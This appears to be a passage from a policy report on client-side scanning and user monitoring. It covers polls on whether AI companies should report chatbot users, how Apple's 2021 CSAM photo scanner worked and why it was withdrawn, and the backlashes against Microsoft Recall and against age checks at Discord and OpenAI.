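Specialists don't agree on what scanning involves either. For *Mental Models, Expectations and Implications of Client-Side Scanning* (2024), Bhardwaj, Guthoff and colleagues (2024) interviewed 28 experts from fields including child protection, law enforcement, digital rights and academia. The interviewer asked them to explain client-side scanning as they would to a friend without technical knowledge, and asked most of them to draw it. Their descriptions differed on four points:

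- how the software recognises its target: by comparing hashes or by machine learning
- what it examines: images alone, or also text, audio, databases and even the way someone uses the phone
- when it runs: when the user sends or uploads something, or at any time
- where it runs: inside one app, in the operating system, or deeper in the device

These choices determine how intrusive the system is. One expert noted that people who object to scanning inside WhatsApp can stop using it, but they can't so easily avoid a scanner that Apple, Google or the phone's maker builds into the device. Suppose a child protection worker has in mind a hash check on photos sent through one app, while a privacy lawyer imagines software that reads everything on the phone. They could disagree about whether "client-side scanning" is proportionate, and each could be right about the system they are picturing.

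Bhardwaj and colleagues had planned to present the experts with four scenarios, including scanning for copyright infringement and for advertising. They cut these to one because the descriptions were influencing what the experts thought a scanner could look for. Some experts expected that a system built to find CSAM would later be used to scan for other things.

Poll respondents have to fill in these details. The German survey specified software from the manufacturer but not whether it used hashes or machine learning. The Eurobarometer separated known images from new ones but did not specify where the software would run. A question about AI companies "reporting users" is just as incomplete, because it could refer to a hash match on an uploaded photo or to a reviewer's judgement after reading weeks of someone's conversations.

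### Reporting chatbot users

The Angus Reid Institute's *Banning children under 16 from social media platforms widely supported by parents* (2026) includes a question about reporting. The institute, a non-profit Canadian pollster, surveyed 4,005 adults from its online panel between 11 and 17 March 2026 and weighted the results to match the population. The survey took place a month after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI had banned the suspect months before the shooting but had not alerted the police.

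The question was whether the law should require companies like OpenAI to report to the Canadian authorities in "situations like this", where someone uses a chatbot "to discuss illegal, or potentially illegal, topics".

| Group | Yes, even if potentially illegal | Yes, if illegal | No, not at all | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 32% | 45% | 9% | 15% |
| Men 18–34 | 17% | 47% | 14% | 21% |
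| Men 35–54 | 21% | 46% | 19% | 14% |
| Men 55+ | 43% | 40% | 7% | 10% |
| Women 18–34 | 25% | 51% | 5% | 19% |
| Women 35–54 | 29% | 47% | 6% | 18% |
| Women 55+ | 46% | 41% | 2% | 11% |

Support differed most for the broadest duty, which would require companies to report even potentially illegal activity. About 21% of people under 35 wanted this, compared with about 45% of those aged 55 and over. Men were more likely than women of the same age to reject any duty to report, and men aged 35 to 54 were the most opposed.

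The most popular answer, to report only what is illegal, would be hard to apply. Someone who asks ChatGPT how long an opioid stays in the blood might be a patient, a worried parent, a novelist or a dealer, and the company sees only the text and perhaps some earlier chats. Whether anyone has broken the law usually depends on intentions and events outside the conversation, and on a legal judgement that the police and courts would make later, if at all. Known CSAM is the main exception, because the images themselves are illegal and a hash match is strong evidence that a file is one of them.

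A company that had to be sure of a crime before reporting it would report very little besides such images. To prevent an attack, it would have to act on suspicion and report activity that is only potentially illegal, an option just 32% of Canadians chose. The phrase "if it's illegal" is also ambiguous, because it could refer to the conversation or to its topic, and talking about a crime such as burglary is usually legal.

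The institute adds the two "yes" answers together and reports that three-quarters of Canadians want companies to be required to report users who break the law. In the same survey, 54% chose an answer that excludes reporting merely potential crimes. Neither total shows what people would think of the standard OpenAI was using at the time, "credible and imminent planning" of serious violence, because that standard concerns danger and the survey question was only about legality.

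### From a poll to a working system

For a company, the most useful finding in these polls is which purposes get more support than others. The German participants judged the same software for each crime, so the large gap in support between child abuse and drug use is better evidence than any single percentage. An AI company can expect more public support for flagging evidence of child abuse than for flagging talk of drug use, even if it uses the same classifiers and reviewers for both.

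The size of the majority supporting a system is a poor guide to whether it would provoke a backlash. In the German survey, 114 people, about 11% of the sample, disapproved of scanning in every scenario they saw, whatever its purpose, and 89 of them gave sensible written reasons. *Chat Control 2.0* (2026), from the Central European Digital Media Observatory (CEDMO), reports a nine-country survey in which six in ten people thought the planned EU rules would improve online safety, while a fifth were willing to protest against them. People who mildly approve of a scanner seldom campaign for it, so a determined minority can dominate the public argument.

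A company's users may also differ from the public. If they are younger, as the users in some chatbot studies are, national polls will overstate their support for scanning and reporting. Most of these questions also concerned other people's crimes, whereas a poll of 13- to 17-year-olds in 13 EU countries asked how monitoring would affect the respondents themselves. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups that opposes the EU plans, reports in *Poll* (2023) that 80% would not feel comfortable being politically active or exploring their sexuality if the authorities could monitor their communications for child sexual abuse. Those teenagers could still want the police to catch abusers.

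People who support a law may not support a company that acts on its own initiative. The Canadian question and the child protection groups' polls were about legal duties, which lawmakers would debate and courts could review. A company that writes its own reporting rules lacks the authority of a law, and the German participants were less willing to let companies investigate than to let the police do it. Even a three-quarters majority for mandatory reporting therefore doesn't show how many people would accept OpenAI or Anthropic deciding for itself whom to report.

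## How Apple's photo scanning worked, and why it was withdrawn

In August 2021 Apple announced a scanner to find images of child sexual abuse, the purpose for scanning that people accept most readily in polls. Its cryptography would have kept Apple from learning anything about the photos of nearly all its users. Apple paused the launch a month later and gave up the plan in December 2022. The lasting objections were about what Apple, or a government, could do with a scanner that worked, and had little to do with false accusations.

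### From a photo to a report

The system checked only photos being uploaded to iCloud Photos, Apple's online photo storage. If a user turned iCloud Photos off, the phone checked nothing. Suppose someone with iCloud Photos turned on photographs a birthday cake.

The phone first uses an algorithm called NeuralHash to compute a perceptual hash of the picture. According to Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021), even a black-and-white copy of a colour photo gets the same hash as the original. NeuralHash doesn't assess what a picture shows, so it can't find new photographs of abuse.

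The list of known images came from child safety organisations. In the United States, NCMEC is the only non-governmental organisation that may legally hold such material, so Apple couldn't inspect the images behind the list. In a threat model published the same month, Apple (2021) assumed that a wrong image might get onto a list by mistake or through coercion. To guard against this, it would use only hashes that at least two organisations under different governments had submitted independently.

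Apple "blinded" the list before putting it on every phone. It combined each hash with a secret number that only its servers held, which made the entries look random. *A Review of the Cryptography Behind the Apple PSI System* (Pinkas, 2021) explains that users would have to break a widely trusted form of encryption to recover the hashes.

Apple compared the cake picture with this unreadable list using private set intersection, a technique that finds the items two parties' lists share without revealing the rest. For example, two shops could use it to find their shared customers without showing each other their full customer lists. In Apple's version, only the server could detect a match.

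*The Apple PSI System* (Bhowmick, Boneh and colleagues, 2021) sets out the mathematics. The phone uses the picture's hash to find a position in the blinded list. It mixes the entry there with the hash and fresh random numbers to produce an encryption key and a clue for Apple's server. If the entry came from the same hash, the server can use its secret number to turn the clue into the key. Otherwise, as with the cake, the server can't unlock anything. The phone carries out the same steps in both cases, so its owner can't discover the result.

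The phone uploads each photo with a "safety voucher", which contains the hash and a low-resolution copy of the image inside two layers of encryption. A match lets Apple open the outer layer. The same key opens the inner layer of all the user's vouchers, and each outer layer holds one piece of that key.

Apple divided that key using threshold secret sharing, which splits a secret into pieces so that a fixed number of them can reconstruct it but any fewer reveal nothing. The simplest version uses a straight line. The secret is the height at which the line crosses the vertical axis, and each piece is a point on the line. Two points determine the line, and so the secret, but one point leaves every height possible. Curves that take more points to determine allow higher thresholds. Apple planned to start with a threshold of 30 matching images, so nobody at Apple could have viewed even the matching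 photos in an account with fewer than 30.

By opening the outer layers, Apple could still have counted an account's matches before they reached the threshold of 30. To prevent this, phones would also have sent synthetic vouchers that looked like matches but didn't count towards the threshold. Apple could have separated the real matches from the synthetic ones only after the account crossed the threshold.

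At that point Apple's servers could open only the matching vouchers. The servers would compare the small copies with the list again, using a second hash algorithm, and pass any confirmed matches to an Apple employee. If the employee saw that the images were CSAM, Apple would disable the account and report the user to NCMEC, which works with the police. Users could appeal to get their accounts back.

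Pinkas, a cryptographer whose review Apple published, thought the design struck an excellent balance between privacy and usefulness. Scanning on a company's servers at this scale requires unencrypted images, whereas Apple's method would reveal only a user's matching photos, and only once their number reached a threshold.

### The odds of a wrongful flag

Apple tested NeuralHash on 100 million photographs that weren't CSAM and found three false matches with NCMEC's list. It then assumed a higher error rate of one in a million images. Apple describes the difference as two orders of magnitude, but the assumed rate is about 33 times the measured rate.

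For a library of 100,000 photos, an error rate of one in a million gives an average of λ = 0.1 false matches. If the errors are independent, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of exactly *k* false matches:

P(*k*) = exp(−λ) × λᵏ / *k*!

For *k* = 30 this is 0.905 × 10⁻³⁰ / (2.65 × 10³²), or about 3.4 × 10⁻⁶³. Including the chance of more than 30 matches hardly changes the answer.

Apple's public claim was far more cautious, putting the chance of wrongly flagging a given account at less than one in a trillion (10⁻¹²) per year. Much of the difference arises because Apple assumed that every photo library was larger than the largest real one. In the formula above, a threshold of 30 gives odds of one in a trillion for a library of nearly six million photos. For 100,000 photos, a threshold of eight would have been enough. Apple's caution also meant that it would not have reported someone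 with 29 known abuse images.

Even at the cautious figure of one in a trillion per account per year, a system covering a billion accounts would wrongly flag one every thousand years, on average.

These results assume that errors are independent, but photos in a real library are often related. Suppose the 100,000 photos were 3,333 bursts of 30 nearly identical shots, and every shot in a burst had the same hash. The protocol counts photos even if their hashes are identical, so one falsely matched burst would reach the threshold. The chance of a wrongful flag would then be about 3,333 in a million, or one in 300. Real libraries are far more varied than this, but the example shows how heavily the 10⁻⁶³ figure depends on the assumption of independence.

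Errors could also be concentrated among certain users. Open Privacy, a Canadian research group, objected that nobody outside Apple knew what the test photos were like, and that NeuralHash might not work equally well on all images. Suppose one user in a million takes a kind of picture that NeuralHash falsely matches one time in a thousand. A user with 100,000 such photos would have about 100 false matches and would almost certainly be flagged. A billion users would include a thousand such people, but they would raise the average error rate by only one in a billion, so a test on 100 million photos would probably miss the problem.

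These people would still have had the second hash and the human reviewer to protect them from a false report. If the second hash had failed too, an Apple employee would have looked at small copies of their private photos and seen that they weren't CSAM. A wrongful flag is therefore an intrusion, but a much less serious one than a wrongful report.

The Poisson formula doesn't apply to deliberate errors. *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) reports that an early version of NeuralHash was already on iPhones, and that outsiders took barely two weeks to reverse-engineer it. Within 48 hours of the code's publication, anonymous programmers had produced collisions, meaning different images with the same hash. Two pairs of unrelated photos in ImageNet, a research collection of 14 million images, also collided by accident.

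A collision between two arbitrary pictures wouldn't have triggered anything, because a photo had to match one on the list. Apple had also anticipated the attack and included a second hash for that reason. But protesters or offenders could have used engineered images to overload the reviewers. Abelson and colleagues also cite an experiment on perceptual hashing in which nearly invisible changes let 99.9% of the images escape detection. The people most determined to evade the scanner could therefore have had a good chance of succeeding.

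### What the mathematics left open

*Bugs in our Pockets* has 14 authors, including Ronald Rivest and Whitfield Diffie, two of the founders of modern cryptography. It came out in October 2021, after Apple had paused the launch, so it can't have caused the pause. But it develops objections that other critics had raised in August, and it remains the fullest statement of the case against the system.

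One objection is about who controls the list. Because the images are illegal to possess, the public can't inspect them and has to trust that the list contains only CSAM. Private set intersection doesn't solve this problem, because it guarantees only that Apple learns about photos that match the list, whatever is on it. If the list contained photographs from a banned protest, the guarantee would still hold and matches to those photographs would not be false positives, so even a false positive rate of zero wouldn't protect the people who had them.

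Apple described several safeguards against governments using the system to search for other images. A hash would go on the list only if organisations under two different governments had both supplied it. Every phone in the world would carry the same list, and Apple would publish a code computed from it so that users and auditors could detect a substitution. If the system flagged a picture of a protest, Apple's reviewers would see that it wasn't CSAM and decline to report it. A government would therefore have to get the image into two organisations' lists and also coerce the reviewers. Apple promised to refuse all requests to add images that weren't CSAM.

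Abelson and colleagues reply that these safeguards last only as long as Apple is able and willing to maintain them. They add that governments can collude, and ask what Apple would do if Russia and Belarus submitted a list together. Auditors could confirm that Apple had used the hashes it received, but they would still have to trust the organisations about what the images showed.

They also point out that Apple had moved its Chinese users' iCloud data to data centres controlled by a state-owned company, and had removed a voting app linked to the opposition leader Alexei Navalny from its Russian store. Apple's promise to refuse government requests to alter the list is less reassuring because it had given way to governments before, though these examples don't show that it would have done so again.

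Function creep makes the concern about government pressure more serious. A government that wants to search phones for forbidden pictures must first make Apple build a scanner. Once one exists, Apple can no longer refuse on the grounds that it has no such system, and the government needs only a new entry on the list, a lower threshold or an update that covers other types of file. Abelson and colleagues argue that "only the lack of a software update" would keep the scanner from examining text, voice or video.

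Their clearest precedent is Green Dam, software that China required on all new personal computers from 2009. The authorities advertised it as a pornography filter, but it also searched for terms such as "Falun Gong", the name of a banned spiritual movement, and reported them. The comparison is imperfect because Green Dam was a government project from the start, not a company's tool that a government later took over. Governments can also order a company to build a scanner from scratch, so the argument is about how much easier and more likely misuse becomes once a scanner exists, which nobody has a good way to measure.

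Critics also objected to scanning on the owner's device. Most companies that scan for CSAM check files on their own servers. Apple moved part of the check to the phone, which it considered more private because it would learn less about each user. Abelson and colleagues argued that scanning on the phone crossed the boundary between what people share and what they keep to themselves. Antivirus software also inspects files on a device, but it does so to protect the owner, whereas the results of Apple's scan could be used to report the owner to the authorities.

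Apple and its critics could both be right about the design, because Apple was judging it by how much information the company would receive, and the critics by how much the software could be made to search. Most people may not have shared the critics' concern, since approval in the German survey was almost the same wherever the scanning took place.

The low error rate addressed the fear of a false accusation, but not the fear that the list would be changed or the objection that Apple had no right to search a customer's phone. Apple could respond to the fear about the list with safeguards and promises, which people would believe if they trusted the company, but that trust couldn't settle whether the search itself was legitimate.

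### The case for going ahead

Child protection groups welcomed the plan. NCMEC called it "a game changer", according to The Markup, and US senator Richard Blumenthal also praised it. Supporters focused on the victims, who know that people are still copying and storing pictures of their abuse. In a 2023 email to Apple, Sarah Gardner, head of the campaign group Heat Initiative, argued that finding these images protects the survivors' own privacy. On this view, both users and survivors have privacy at stake, and a system that ignored everything except known abuse images was an unusually careful compromise.

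Supporters also point to how little CSAM a company reports when it doesn't look for it. Google, Meta, Amazon and TikTok each made more than a million reports to NCMEC in 2025, while Apple made fewer than 300, according to Heat Initiative (2026). The number of reports depends on how a service works and how hard the company searches, so this gap can't show how much CSAM is on iCloud. Heat Initiative also reproduces a 2020 message in which an Apple executive, Eric Friedman, told a colleague that Apple was the "greatest" platform for distributing CSAM. The message suggests that people inside Apple considered the problem serious before the company announced the scanner, though it doesn't measure the amount of CSAM either.

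In a leaked memo, NCMEC dismissed the critics as the "screeching voices of the minority". Judging by the polls, they may well have been a minority, but they included many of the specialists whom journalists and worried users would ask for an explanation, and insulting them didn't answer their arguments.

### How the plan fell apart

Apple announced the scanner on 5 August 2021 together with two other features. One added warnings and advice to Siri and Search. The other, in the Messages app, used a classifier on the phone to warn children before they viewed or sent a sexually explicit image. Parents had to turn it on, and could choose to receive a notification if a child under 13 went ahead. The feature sent nothing to Apple and didn't compare images with any list.

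The photo scanner searched only for known images, and the Messages classifier reported nobody to Apple or the police. But people confused the two systems. A parent who had heard that Apple would look for explicit pictures of children might easily have feared that a photo of their toddler in the bath would lead to a police report. In an interview about a week later, Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, acknowledged the confusion and tried to explain how the features differed (MacRumors, *Craig Federighi Acknowledges Confusion Around Apple Child Safety Features*, 2021).

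Better publicity would have cleared up some of this, but the Messages feature also had informed critics. New America's *A Technical Explainer on Apple’s Concerning Privacy Changes* warned that the feature could reveal a young person's sexuality to hostile parents. Because Apple announced everything at once, groups with different worries had reason to oppose the same package.

Opposition grew quickly. Security researchers, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (a digital rights group) and some Apple employees criticised the plan, and more than 7,500 people signed an open letter against it. On 19 August a coalition urged Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, to abandon the company's plans to "build surveillance capabilities" into its products, in a letter published by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2021). More than 90 organisations signed it, according to the Urban Justice Center.

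Apple responded with more technical detail. In mid-August it disclosed its match threshold of 30, which it had at first withheld. ITPro's *Apple shifts stance on CSAM scanning following widespread criticism* treats this as a change of position. The disclosure strengthened Apple's answer on false alarms, but much of the criticism was about government power.

In September Apple paused the launch to "collect input and make improvements". It released the Messages warnings in December 2021, and a year later it announced that it had dropped its plan to scan iCloud for CSAM. The timing makes it very likely that the backlash caused the pause. The reason for the cancellation 15 months later is less clear, because by then Apple had consulted many outside groups and could have changed its mind about the risks.

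### Apple's explanation in 2023

Apple gave its fullest explanation only after Gardner told the company that Heat Initiative was about to campaign publicly for scanning. Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's director of user privacy and child safety, replied on 31 August 2023 that Apple had concluded that scanning was "not practically possible to implement" without endangering users' security and privacy. Apple released both Gardner's email and the reply (Apple, 2023).

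Critics had already given several of the reasons in 2021. Neuenschwander warned that scanning for one type of content "opens the door for bulk surveillance" and could create demand for searches of encrypted messages. He also asked in the letter how users could be sure that nobody had reconfigured the tool to look for political activity. Two years earlier, Apple had answered that question with its two-government rule, its audits and its promise to refuse. Neuenschwander didn't say which of these safeguards had failed, or identify any flaw in the cryptography.

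The letter added that scanning would give data thieves new weaknesses to exploit, and that systems on other platforms had caught innocent parents who shared ordinary pictures of their babies. The second point is a weak argument against Apple's design, though a better one against classifiers that try to recognise new abuse images. A new family photo wouldn't be on Apple's list of known images, so it could match only by accident, and no one would look until 30 such accidents had happened.

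Apple had a commercial reason to present the decision as a matter of principle, since privacy is central to its brand. Even so, by adopting the argument about function creep, Apple made it difficult to bring back a similar but more accurate scanner, because a lower error rate wouldn't remove that objection.

### Pressure to start again

The dispute continued after Apple withdrew the plan, but some of the pressure on the company now came from people harmed by the lack of scanning rather than people who feared it. A proposal for a report on the costs and benefits of Apple's decisions about CSAM detection won 8.91% of the shareholder vote, according to PRI's *Report on Costs and Benefits of Child Sex Abuse Material-Identifying Software*.

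Victims began suing Apple in 2024 over images stored on iCloud. Apple relied on Section 230, a US law that shields online services from liability for what their users post. In July 2026 a federal judge, Noël Wise, accepted that defence and dismissed a proposed class action by two victims, who cannot refile it. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Judge dismisses lawsuit against Apple over alleged child sexual abuse material* (2026), Wise found that no existing law requires companies to search for CSAM and that lawmakers would have to fix the problem. Law360's *Apple Again Beats Suit Over CSAM Detection Failures* reports that Wise also wrote that the victims "deserve better" and called on both Apple and lawmakers to act.

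West Virginia's attorney general instead sued Apple under consumer protection law in February 2026. The state argues that Apple can't claim to be a passive host because it controls the whole iCloud system. In July, Douglas (2026) reported in *Lawsuit Against Apple To Remain In State Court* that the case will stay in West Virginia's courts.

Governments are also asking for new on-device controls. In September 2026 the UK's culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, announced legislation under which companies such as Apple and Google would have to make children's phones and tablets block nude pictures, whether a child tried to take, send or look at one, according to MacDailyNews' *UK to force Apple, Google to block nude images on kids’ devices* (2026). The plan is closer to the Messages warnings, which Apple kept after the backlash, than to the photo scanner, although a compulsory block is stricter than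 a warning that a child can dismiss.

Apple has returned to checking some iCloud content, but only when users make it public. In November 2026 it said it would check for harmful content in files shared through links that anyone can open, starting with software updates due in December. Users who break the rules could lose their accounts or be referred to the police, according to AppleInsider's *iCloud's 'Anyone with the Link' option will trigger Apple content checks* (2026). Mehrotra (2026), in *Apple will check your public iCloud links for harmful content*, notes an exception connected with Advanced Data Protection, Apple's optional end-to-end encryption for iCloud. Unlike the 2021 design, the new check leaves private photo libraries alone, so it can't find the collections that the earlier scanner was meant to detect unless their owners share them publicly.

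## When companies back down after a backlash

Apple abandoned its scanner, but other companies that faced similar protests have changed the product and launched it later, or carried on. Microsoft spent almost a year reworking Recall, a feature that saves pictures of a PC's screen, and then released it. Discord, a chat service, postponed worldwide age checks in February 2026 and introduced them in September. OpenAI has kept the age checks it began in January 2026.

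### How a backlash develops

A privacy backlash usually begins when a company announces a practice or an outsider reveals it. Someone then describes the practice in an easily repeated sentence. Experts examine whether the worry is justified, and campaign groups or the company's own staff may object. The company can then continue the practice, explain it better, narrow it, delay it or withdraw it.

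Microsoft's Recall went through most of this process in under four weeks. Microsoft announced it on 20 May 2024 as a feature that would take regular snapshots of the screen, analyse them on the PC and let the owner search them. Microsoft first intended to switch it on by default, according to Gizmodo Australia's *Microsoft Says You Don't Have to Use Recall On Copilot+*. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, compared it to a "photographic memory". CRN's *Microsoft Makes Security, Privacy Changes To Recall Feature For Copilot+ PCs* quotes a warning from 22 May that hackers would target executives' laptops, that governments could use malware to find journalists' sources, and that another user of the same PC could impersonate its owner.

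Security researchers then found specific faults. *Microsoft is reworking Recall after researchers point out its security problems* reports that someone without administrator access could reach the screenshots of any user on a PC, and that Recall did little or nothing to remove sensitive information from them. These faults were harder to answer with reassurance than a general unease would have been, because other people could check them. On 7 June Microsoft promised to make Recall opt-in, require users to prove their identity before searching, and encrypt more of the data. Six days later it cancelled the general release planned for 18 June and limited Recall to volunteer testers, according to its *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024).

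A description of a company's plan can spread even if it is inaccurate. Many Discord users believed that they would have to scan their faces or upload identity documents to keep using the service. In Discord's *Getting Global Age Assurance Right*, the company's co-founder Stanislav Vishnevskiy replied that over 90% of users would never have to verify their age, and admitted that Discord had explained the plan badly. The misunderstanding was understandable, since PocketGamer.biz's *Discord delays global age verification rollout to the second half of 2026* describes the original announcement as requiring all users to verify their age from March or accept a version suitable for teenagers. A 2025 breach in Discord's customer service operation, which affected 70,000 people, had also given users a recent reason to distrust the company.

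Personal stories can keep a controversy going. *Narratives* (2022), a study of privacy discussions on Reddit, found that people who feel a product has violated their privacy often describe the experience at length, which can create bad publicity for the company.

### Microsoft Recall

Recall doesn't send its snapshots to Microsoft, so it isn't a case of a company monitoring its users. But the backlash shows that people may object to surveillance software on their own device even when the company sees none of the results.

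The redesign addressed the researchers' complaints one by one. Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024) says that Recall stays off unless the user turns it on, and that users can remove it entirely. The encryption keys are tied to each user's sign-in, so other people with accounts on the PC can't decrypt that user's snapshots. Searches run in an isolated part of the computer's memory that even an administrator can't access. A filter is meant to keep passwords, card numbers and national identity numbers out of the snapshots. Microsoft's security team spent months attacking the system, and an outside firm reviewed it separately.

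Microsoft released Recall on Copilot+ PCs, its computers with AI hardware, in April 2025 and planned to release it in Europe later that year, according to Microsoft's *Copilot+ PCs are the most performant Windows PCs ever built* (2025). Recall still takes the periodic snapshots that caused the outcry, but only for users who opt in.

The release didn't settle the dispute. The BL:UF's *Microsoft Rebuilt Windows Recall After a Security Disaster*, from September 2026, reports that a researcher who had broken the original version also got into the new one with an ordinary Windows login. Microsoft replied that the feature was working as designed. Earlier in the year, Windows Central's *You won* cited unnamed sources who said Microsoft believed Recall had failed in its current form and was looking for ways to rework it.

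If those sources are right, privacy fears may still not be the main cause. Fewer than one in ten Windows 11 PCs can run Recall, and some owners may have no use for it. But Recall's reputation seems to have affected what came next. In October 2026, *Microsoft's Project Pantheon could be the Recall alternative Windows 11 needs* (Huculak, 2026) described a test app that stores only what users deliberately save. Microsoft hasn't said the app will replace Recall, but the initial reaction was still "rather negative", according to TechRadar's *Windows 11 could get a very different take on Recall*.

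### Age checks at Discord and OpenAI

In February 2026 Discord promised to do five things before it expanded its age checks worldwide: offer more ways to prove age, name its outside vendors, create a separate channel type for spoilers and sensitive topics, explain its automatic system, and publish figures on how often it asked people to verify. It also decided not to use Persona, an identity-checking company it had tested in the UK, because Persona didn't estimate age from faces entirely on the user's phone.

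When Discord launched the checks in September, adults could prove their age with a credit card or let Apple's or Google's app store share their age range. But much of the scheme hadn't changed. Discord still estimates most people's ages from signals such as how long an account has existed and which communities it belongs to, and says it doesn't look at messages. As in February, it expects to ask fewer than 10% of users for proof. People who don't provide it can keep chatting with friends but can't open age-restricted content.

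The protest therefore changed the timing and the methods of proof more than the principle. Discord may also slightly overstate its users' influence. In September it said its February plan had included only face estimation and identity documents, and that it had added the alternatives because of feedback. But its February statement said credit card checks were already in development.

Laws limited how far Discord could retreat. During the delay, it kept its checks in the UK and Australia, where the law didn't let it rely on its own age estimates. It then introduced checks in Brazil and Texas, as new laws required, before the worldwide launch. Killian (2026), in *Discord Pushes Age Checks With AI Facial Scans Despite User Resistance*, attributes that launch to pressure from legislators too.

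OpenAI's checks work similarly but leave adults with less choice. ChatGPT's age prediction uses the times of day when someone is active, the account's age and the age the user gave at sign-up. If it classes an adult as a minor, the adult can regain full access by sending a selfie to Persona, the company that Discord turned down. IT Brief Australia reports that Persona matches the face to an identity document and typically deletes the material within seven days. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the system can override the date of birth a user gave, and OpenAI stops running it once an adult has verified. A misclassified adult who doesn't want to verify can keep using the account, but with the protections meant for teenagers.

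OpenAI was under pressure to do more for teenagers when it introduced age prediction in ChatGPT. Some teenagers had become dangerously dependent on chatbots, in a few cases with fatal results, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls out age prediction to apply teen safeguards in ChatGPT*. OpenAI also had a commercial reason: it was planning to allow adult content.

People can support the purpose of these checks and still dislike the method. *The vast majority of you think AI chatbot firms should report suspected violence* (El Shennawy, 2026) describes a survey of subscribers to The Logic, a Canadian business publication. About two-thirds supported banning children aged 14 and under from social media, but some of them opposed enforcing the ban with age-verification technology. Fewer than 1% of respondents greatly trusted technology companies with their personal data. The respondents don't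 represent Canadians in general, but a company that adds age checks because the public wants children protected could easily meet the same objection.

### What distinguishes the cases

The table compares the plans as the companies first announced them, except where it notes a later change.

| Case | On by default | Surprise | Runs on the user's device | Brand built on privacy | How users could avoid it | Legal duty | Outcome |
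|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's photo scanning | Yes, with iCloud Photos | Yes | Partly | Yes | Turn off iCloud Photos | No | Paused, then withdrawn |
| Microsoft's Recall | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Turn it off | No | Delayed, made opt-in, secured, released |
| Discord's age checks | Yes | Yes | Face checks, after the redesign | No | Give up age-restricted content | In some places | Delayed, given more options, launched |
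| OpenAI's age prediction | Yes | Less so | No | No | Verify as an adult | Not its stated reason | Kept |

All four companies planned to apply the practice unless users acted, so defaults can't explain why only Apple withdrew. Surprise may have contributed to the retreats by Apple, Microsoft and Discord, but it doesn't explain why Apple withdrew and the other two didn't. OpenAI had at least published its principles on protecting teenagers before it launched age prediction.

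People objected even when they could easily avoid the practice. Apple's customers could have turned off iCloud Photos, and Recall's critics could have turned off Recall, yet both Apple and Microsoft backed down. Many objectors were worried about other people or about what the software might become, so being able to avoid it themselves didn't address their concerns. Rival products existed in every case, but a group of friends on Discord would have to agree to switch together.

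Public reaction to on-device processing depends on what happens to the result. Apple's critics objected to moving part of a search onto the phone because the search could end in a report to the authorities. Discord offered on-device facial age estimation as a concession, since the image would stay on the phone and the company would learn only the user's age group. An AI company therefore can't assume that people will accept or reject a check just because of where it runs.

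Apple is the only one of the four companies whose brand is built on privacy. *Your Privacy is Your Responsibility* (2025), a study of posts on the question-and-answer site Quora, quotes a user who described Apple as "the ones that care about you and your data". Customers who buy a phone for that reason have more cause to feel betrayed, and critics can quote the company's own advertising. This may help explain the withdrawal, but one such company isn't enough to show that it did.

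Legal duty is a better-supported explanation because Discord introduced checks where new laws required them and waited elsewhere. The company, service and controversy were the same everywhere, so differences in brand or product are unlikely to explain the pattern.

The table doesn't show that Microsoft could make its feature optional without defeating its purpose, while Apple could not. Recall is meant to help the person who turns it on, so it still works for that person if everyone else declines. A scanner for abuse images would be almost useless if offenders could decline it and keep storing photos in the same place. Most monitoring for misuse has this problem, so AI companies can't copy Microsoft's most effective concession. Discord found a partial substitute by asking for proof of age only when people wanted restricted content. An AI company could similarly require identity checks only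 for its riskiest capabilities, though it would still have to monitor everyone else for other kinds of misuse.

Four cases can suggest explanations like these but can't establish a rule. Suppose a coin toss decided whether each company had a given feature. The chance that only Apple would have it is 1 in 16. With six unrelated features, the chance that at least one would single out Apple is 1 − (15/16)⁶, or about 32%. So the neat pattern for privacy brands could easily be a coincidence.

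These cases are also well known because people protested. Practices that nobody noticed, or that a company dropped before announcing them, don't become well known. To find out how often protest works, a researcher would need to list the monitoring practices that companies introduced or planned over some period and track what happened to each one, whether or not it got publicity.

### Do most outcries fade?

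In *The Privacy Panic Cycle* (2015), Daniel Castro and Alan McQuinn of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, argue that privacy scares mostly pass and that dire warnings about new technologies "routinely fail to materialize". They divide the cycle into four stages. At first, few people use or worry about a technology. Privacy advocates then raise the alarm, and journalists and politicians amplify it. Fear declines as people try the technology and see its benefits, and eventually everyone moves on. ITIF's *Pew survey offers further evidence privacy panic cycle* (2016) adds that the worries people express in surveys show only that acceptance takes time.

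A company that expects a controversy to pass, and has a law or a strong safety argument behind it, may well be right to wait. Some of the evidence supports this. OpenAI still predicts users' ages, Discord launched its age checks after apologising for how it had announced them, and Microsoft released Recall.

But a practice can survive a backlash even if users never come to like it. Discord cited the spread of age-check laws when it went ahead, and Microsoft released Recall only after making it optional, so neither launch shows that users had changed their minds.

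Warnings can also fail to come true because a company acts on them. If Microsoft had released the first version of Recall, thieves and abusive partners might have used it to read people's screenshots. The protest led Microsoft to fix that version before most customers could get it. Anyone who later counted the victims of the original design would find few or none, and could wrongly conclude that the critics had overreacted.

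ITIF's example of Google Glass, a discontinued head-mounted device, shows that fear can damage a product. Seven in ten consumers said they wouldn't use it because of privacy concerns. Castro and McQuinn consider such fears exaggerated and present the example as a case of fear harming innovation. But even if the fears were exaggerated, they could still have had a large effect.

Some effects of a backlash also appear after news coverage ends. *Ctrl-Shift* (2021), a study of changing attitudes to privacy, cites earlier research suggesting that public feeling substantially influences whether privacy laws pass and how companies and governments handle data. An outcry that does not change one company's practice may still help lawmakers restrict that practice across an industry. Similarly, public concern about children helped produce the laws that now require Discord to check ages.

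## The European fight over scanning private messages

European opponents of message scanning have spent more than four years trying to change a law, whereas the critics of Apple and Microsoft wanted to change a product. The European opponents have so far kept the EU from making scanning compulsory and won an exemption for encrypted messages. But as of December 2026, companies are still allowed to search everyone's unencrypted messages for child sexual abuse.

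The Commission proposes EU laws. The elected Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, then have to agree on a text. They do most of the bargaining in three-way meetings with the Commission called trilogues. A different country takes over the Council's presidency every six months and drafts the governments' compromises.

### Why voluntary scanning needs an exception

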